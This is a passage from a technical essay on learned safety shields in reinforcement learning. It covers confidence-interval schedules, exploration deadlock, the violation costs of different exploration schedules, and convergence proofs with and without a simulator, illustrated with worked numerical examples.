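A shield can prevent this by keeping the lowest upper bound each interval has ever had. Murali and colleagues do something similar by intersecting each new interval with all the earlier ones, so new data can't undo an earlier clearance. But this is safe only if every interval is correct, because a single lucky run could otherwise clear a dangerous action permanently. One remedy is to give the interval after trial n an error probability of δ/(n(n + 1)), so that the probabilities add up to δ over an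 unlimited number of trials. With a δ of 0.001, B then needs 380 trips without a violation instead of 149.

If the intervals stop shrinking, acceptable actions can stay blocked. Suppose a designer bounds action B's failure rate using only action A's record and the assumption that the two rates differ by at most two percentage points. If A fails in 3.5% of episodes, the upper bound on B's failure rate never falls below 5.5%, however long A's record becomes.

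If the transition graph leaves out a real route to a bad state, the shield may allow an unsafe action. If it includes a route that doesn't exist, the shield may block a safe action until it has enough trials to establish that the danger is negligible. Suppose the graph wrongly says that waiting can lead to a violation. After 10,000 trials of waiting, the upper bound on the probability of a violation is about 0.076% per step, or 7.3% over 100 steps, so a shield with a 5% threshold still blocks waiting. With ten times as many trials, the 100-step bound falls to about 0.8%.

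The gap between an action's risk and the threshold matters because a correct interval always contains the true risk. If the threshold is 5% and an action fails exactly 5% of the time, the upper end of its interval can't fall below 5%, and the shield may never allow it. The shield eventually allows actions just below the threshold, but this can take many trials. With Hoeffding's inequality and an error probability of 0.001, an action with an observed violation rate of 4.9% needs about 3.8 million.

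A long lookahead makes it harder to establish that an action is safe. If the probabilities for each step are off by at most η in total, the risk over H steps is off by at most H · η. With a 100-step lookahead, establishing that an action is safe when its risk is one percentage point below the threshold requires an η below 0.01 percentage points under this bound. Real errors seldom add up to this much, but the calculation shows why long lookaheads need so much data.

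With a threshold of zero, the risk of every perfectly safe action is exactly at the threshold. No number of trials can bring the upper bound on that risk down to zero, so the action can be shown to be safe only from the transition graph.

### Unsafe actions need no data, but which are they?

None of the four conditions requires trials of route C, which fails on 40% of trips. A robust shield blocks C by default before the first trip, and the true-model shield would block it too. Further evidence would therefore change the estimate of C's failure rate but not the decision to block it.

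There are two exceptions. In a state like the muddy patch, where every action is above the threshold, the shield needs data to rank the actions. A shield that evaluates mixtures also needs data on how risky an unsafe action is. If A fails in 1% of episodes, the real probabilities allow the agent to take C in about 10% of them. Without data about C, the shield assumes a risk of almost 100% and allows C in only 4%. It correctly limits C but rules out some policies that the true model's shield would allow.

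The larger difficulty is that the agent can't tell in advance which actions it may ignore. Suppose a robust shield must unblock a safe B with at least 95% probability, using only evidence from B itself. The agent must then try B with at least that probability. Before the first try it has no evidence about B, so it is just as likely to try a B that fails on 40% of trips, and the first trip alone then carries at least a 38% chance of a violation (95% × 40%).

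### What it costs to try everything

An agent that does not know which pairs are relevant can meet the first condition by continuing to try all of them forever. Brorholt and colleagues' random exploration does this for every pair the agent can reach, provided training never ends.

But then the violations never end either. Suppose an agent makes a random choice with probability ε in each episode, there are m actions, and one of them fails at a rate r. After N episodes, the random choices of that action have caused on average

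N · (ε / m) · r

violations. This total grows in proportion to N, so it has no upper limit.

The agent can explore less and less often instead. It still tries every route an unlimited number of times if the exploration probabilities add up to infinity. The table shows three schedules for the choice between A, B and C, where k is the number of the episode:

| Chance of a random choice | Random trips along C in a million episodes | Violations on those trips | Episodes until B averages 149 random trips |
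|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in every episode | 16,667 | 6,667 | 8,940 |
| 1/√k | about 666 | about 266 | about 50,000 |
| 1/k | about 5 | about 2 | about 10^194 |

All three schedules satisfy the first condition. Under the last one, C causes hardly any violations, but the shield would effectively never release B. A convergence proof that relies only on unlimited visits therefore doesn't show that the shield will improve within a useful time. If the agent explores even less, with probability 1/k², it makes only about 0.5 random trips along each route in total, and the deadlock is likely to return.

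If an action fails with a fixed probability above zero, any schedule that keeps taking it forever will cause infinitely many violations with probability 1.

The solution is to stop trying an action once the evidence against it is strong enough, as in barrier learning. For single choices with a threshold of zero, Castellano and colleagues prove that the expected number of unsafe choices is then at most the sum of 1/r over all unsafe actions, where r is the probability that the action fails, however long the agent runs. An action that fails 40% of the time adds 2.5 to the sum, and one that fails 0.1% of the time adds 1,000. They contrast this with regret, which must grow without limit in the standard version of such problems, and argue that finding the safe actions is easier than finding the best one.

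### What a simulator makes possible

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that a shield learned from samples can be safe in the unknown environment and close to the best possible. They collect a fixed number of samples for each state-action pair, compute intervals and a shield, and then train the agent. Because they compute the shield only once, the intervals don't have to stay correct over repeated updates.

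Their safety theorem guarantees that every policy the learned shield allows keeps the real probability of a violation within the threshold, provided the intervals contain the true probabilities. In their experiments, they chose the intervals so that, with at least 95% probability, all of them would be correct.

A second theorem limits how much reward the learned shield costs the agent compared with the best policy that is safe in the real environment. When later rewards count for less by a discount factor γ, the loss is at most a fraction

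e + γ^T + x / (κ + x), with x = T · η + Δ

of the whole range of possible returns. T can be any number of steps, so the best bound comes from the T that makes the sum smallest. The formula has three sources of error:

- **Computation.** The term e comes from using upper bounds on the lowest achievable risks instead of exact values. It disappears if the program computes them exactly.
- **An imperfect model.** η is the largest error in the next-state probabilities of any pair, and Δ is the resulting error in the lowest achievable risks.
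- **Switching policies.** The proof follows the best policy for only T steps and then switches to a policy that is safe in the learned model. The reward lost after the switch is at most γ^T of the range.

The fraction x/(κ + x) comes from the same kind of mixing that lets an agent try route B within a safety budget. Under the worst probabilities in the intervals, the best policy might exceed the threshold by x, so the proof mixes in a policy that is below the threshold by κ, just often enough to bring the average back to the threshold. If κ is zero, mixing cannot do this and the bound is useless.

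Suppose γ is 0.95, κ is four percentage points and e is zero. If η is 0.01 percentage points and Δ is 0.5, the bound is about 26% of the range. If both errors are ten times smaller, it is about 4%. The bound goes to zero as the errors do, provided that κ stays above zero, so the shields converge in reward. The proof also shows that every safe policy has a close counterpart among the allowed ones, so the shields become similar in the policies they allow.

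The bound can be very loose for realistic amounts of data. If an action slips 10% of the time, its Clopper-Pearson interval with error probability 0.001 still extends about 0.7 percentage points either side of the estimate after 20,000 samples. With that half-width as η, the bound on the loss is about 95% of the range, even if Δ is zero.

A version for undiscounted rewards replaces T with a bound on the average time before the agent either violates safety or reaches a region where it no longer can. It also requires every model within the intervals to have the same graph. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give a general estimate of N/p_min^N for this average time, where N is the number of states in the combined model of environment and specification. With only ten states and a p_min of 0.1, the estimate is 100 billion steps.

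In practice the shields did much better than these bounds suggest. The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pac-Man game, with from 10 to 20,000 samples per pair. With more samples, agents with robust shields earned higher rewards, which came close to those of agents whose shield used the true probabilities.

In the Pac-Man version mentioned earlier, where the player's moves can slip, no shield could meet the requirement with very few samples, even though the threshold was a lenient 50%. Shields that had to learn the graph also needed a minimum amount of data. In the grid world, the least likely slip has a probability of 2.5%. If that is the p_min, even an action that always has the same result needs about 640 samples before the test can rule out a hidden transition.

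The safety measurements are weaker evidence than the theorem. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used 15 test episodes for each estimate and averaged over three training runs. A policy with a 10% violation rate has a 21% chance of completing 15 episodes without a violation, so a breach of the 5% threshold used in the ordinary Pac-Man game can easily go undetected in such a test.

The near-optimality theorem also doesn't cover one of the streaming tasks. The theorem allows a shield built from a simplified model only if each history in that model corresponds to a single full history. In this task, the simplified model leaves out a buffer that changes at random, so many full histories match the same simplified one. The safety theorem still applies.

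These shields could improve mainly because their data came from a simulator that could sample any state-action pair, including those a cautious shield would block, rather than from a shielded agent. This assumption removes the exploration deadlock. In the one-way corridor, the simulator could place the agent directly in cell 4 and test the last step, although a shielded agent would never leave cell 1.

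It also makes violations harmless, whereas sampling a real route like C 20,000 times would cause about 8,000 of them. The first streaming task has 1,040 states and two actions, so 20,000 samples per state-action pair add up to 41.6 million. A simulator that can start only at the beginning of an episode would be less useful, because the agent would have to reach each pair on its own. Brorholt and colleagues assume this more limited access, and in their experiments some shields stayed much stricter than the true-model shield.

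### Proofs without a simulator

If no risk is acceptable and the designer knows the transition graph, the shield needs no data to converge. Safety then depends only on which next states are possible, so the first shield is already the shield of the true model. Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018) point out in *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* that a designer can therefore compute the safe part of the environment first and then run an ordinary learning method inside it.

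The agent still has to learn how to earn reward there, which can be difficult without risking a violation. *Safe Learning for Near-Optimal Scheduling* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) studies a processor that runs two kinds of job. Hard jobs must never miss a deadline, while soft jobs may miss one for a penalty. The designer knows which running times and gaps between arrivals are possible, but not how likely they are. That is enough to compute every safe scheduling decision in advance, but the scheduler needs data about the soft jobs to keep penalties low.

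In one of their examples, a hard job arrives every four clock ticks, takes two ticks and must finish within two. A soft job arrives every three ticks, takes one or two, and must also finish within two. Only one soft job in four arrives when the processor is free for two ticks. The scheduler can learn the running times from those jobs without endangering a hard one. If it also counted the other soft jobs that finished, it would underestimate how often soft jobs take two ticks.

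Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that a scheduler can learn safely to any accuracy if, for each type of soft job, it can safely reach a moment when a new job of that type arrives and is certain to finish in time. The proof relies on the scheduler being able to return to earlier situations to collect as many samples as it needs. They also show that safe learning is not always possible.

A good model doesn't guarantee a good policy until it is very accurate. Křetínský and colleagues use a result that keeps the loss in average reward below ε if each probability is within

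ε · p_min / (24 · number of states)

of its true value, the estimated rewards are accurate enough and the graph is correct. With 100 states, a p_min of 0.1 and an ε of 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 220 billion trials of each pair. As with the simulator results, practice was kinder. In an experiment with one hard and two soft tasks, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues found that the lowest cost predicted by the learned model quickly approached the true value, long before the guarantee applied.

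For thresholds above zero, OptPess-LP and DOPE converge in reward without a simulator, because their average loss goes to zero. But nothing requires them to keep testing safe actions that earn little reward, so they may never learn all the actions that the true model's shield would allow.

Other proofs, such as those by Turchetta and colleagues and by Roderick and colleagues, give guarantees only for the region that the agent can safely reach from its seed set. Roderick and colleagues point out that without prior knowledge, nobody can guarantee that even the first step is safe.

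*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) applies the same approach to whole policies. Its method starts with policies that are safe under every plausible model and enlarges this set as the agent learns. After finitely many rounds, the set effectively includes every policy that is safe by a chosen margin and reachable through gradual changes. Some safe policies may be reachable only by trying policies that might be unsafe, and the paper treats these as out of reach for any safe method.

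A safety guarantee alone doesn't imply convergence. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent can fall back on a known cautious policy. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over. With high probability, this keeps every training episode within the limit, but the guarantee would hold even if the cautious policy took over at every step. Galesloot and colleagues likewise note that their shield may remain more conservative than one based on the true probabilities.

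### Convergence within a risk budget

An agent with a safe baseline can meet the first condition without a simulator and still keep each episode's average risk within the threshold. As in the earlier mixture, it takes route A in most episodes, but in the remaining 4% or so it explores freely instead of taking route B. As long as episodes restart after a violation, the agent will try every reachable pair an unlimited number of times. If the other three conditions also hold, a shield computed from these data converges to the shield of the true model.

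The number of episodes needed depends heavily on how the agent explores. Suppose an untried action lies at the end of a sequence of ten choices, each with four options. An agent that explores at random gets the whole sequence right about once in a million exploratory episodes. It would need about 10 billion episodes to collect the 380 successful trials required under the interval schedule above. If the agent instead heads straight for the untried action in each exploratory episode, and the steps on the way work reliably, it needs about 9,400 episodes.
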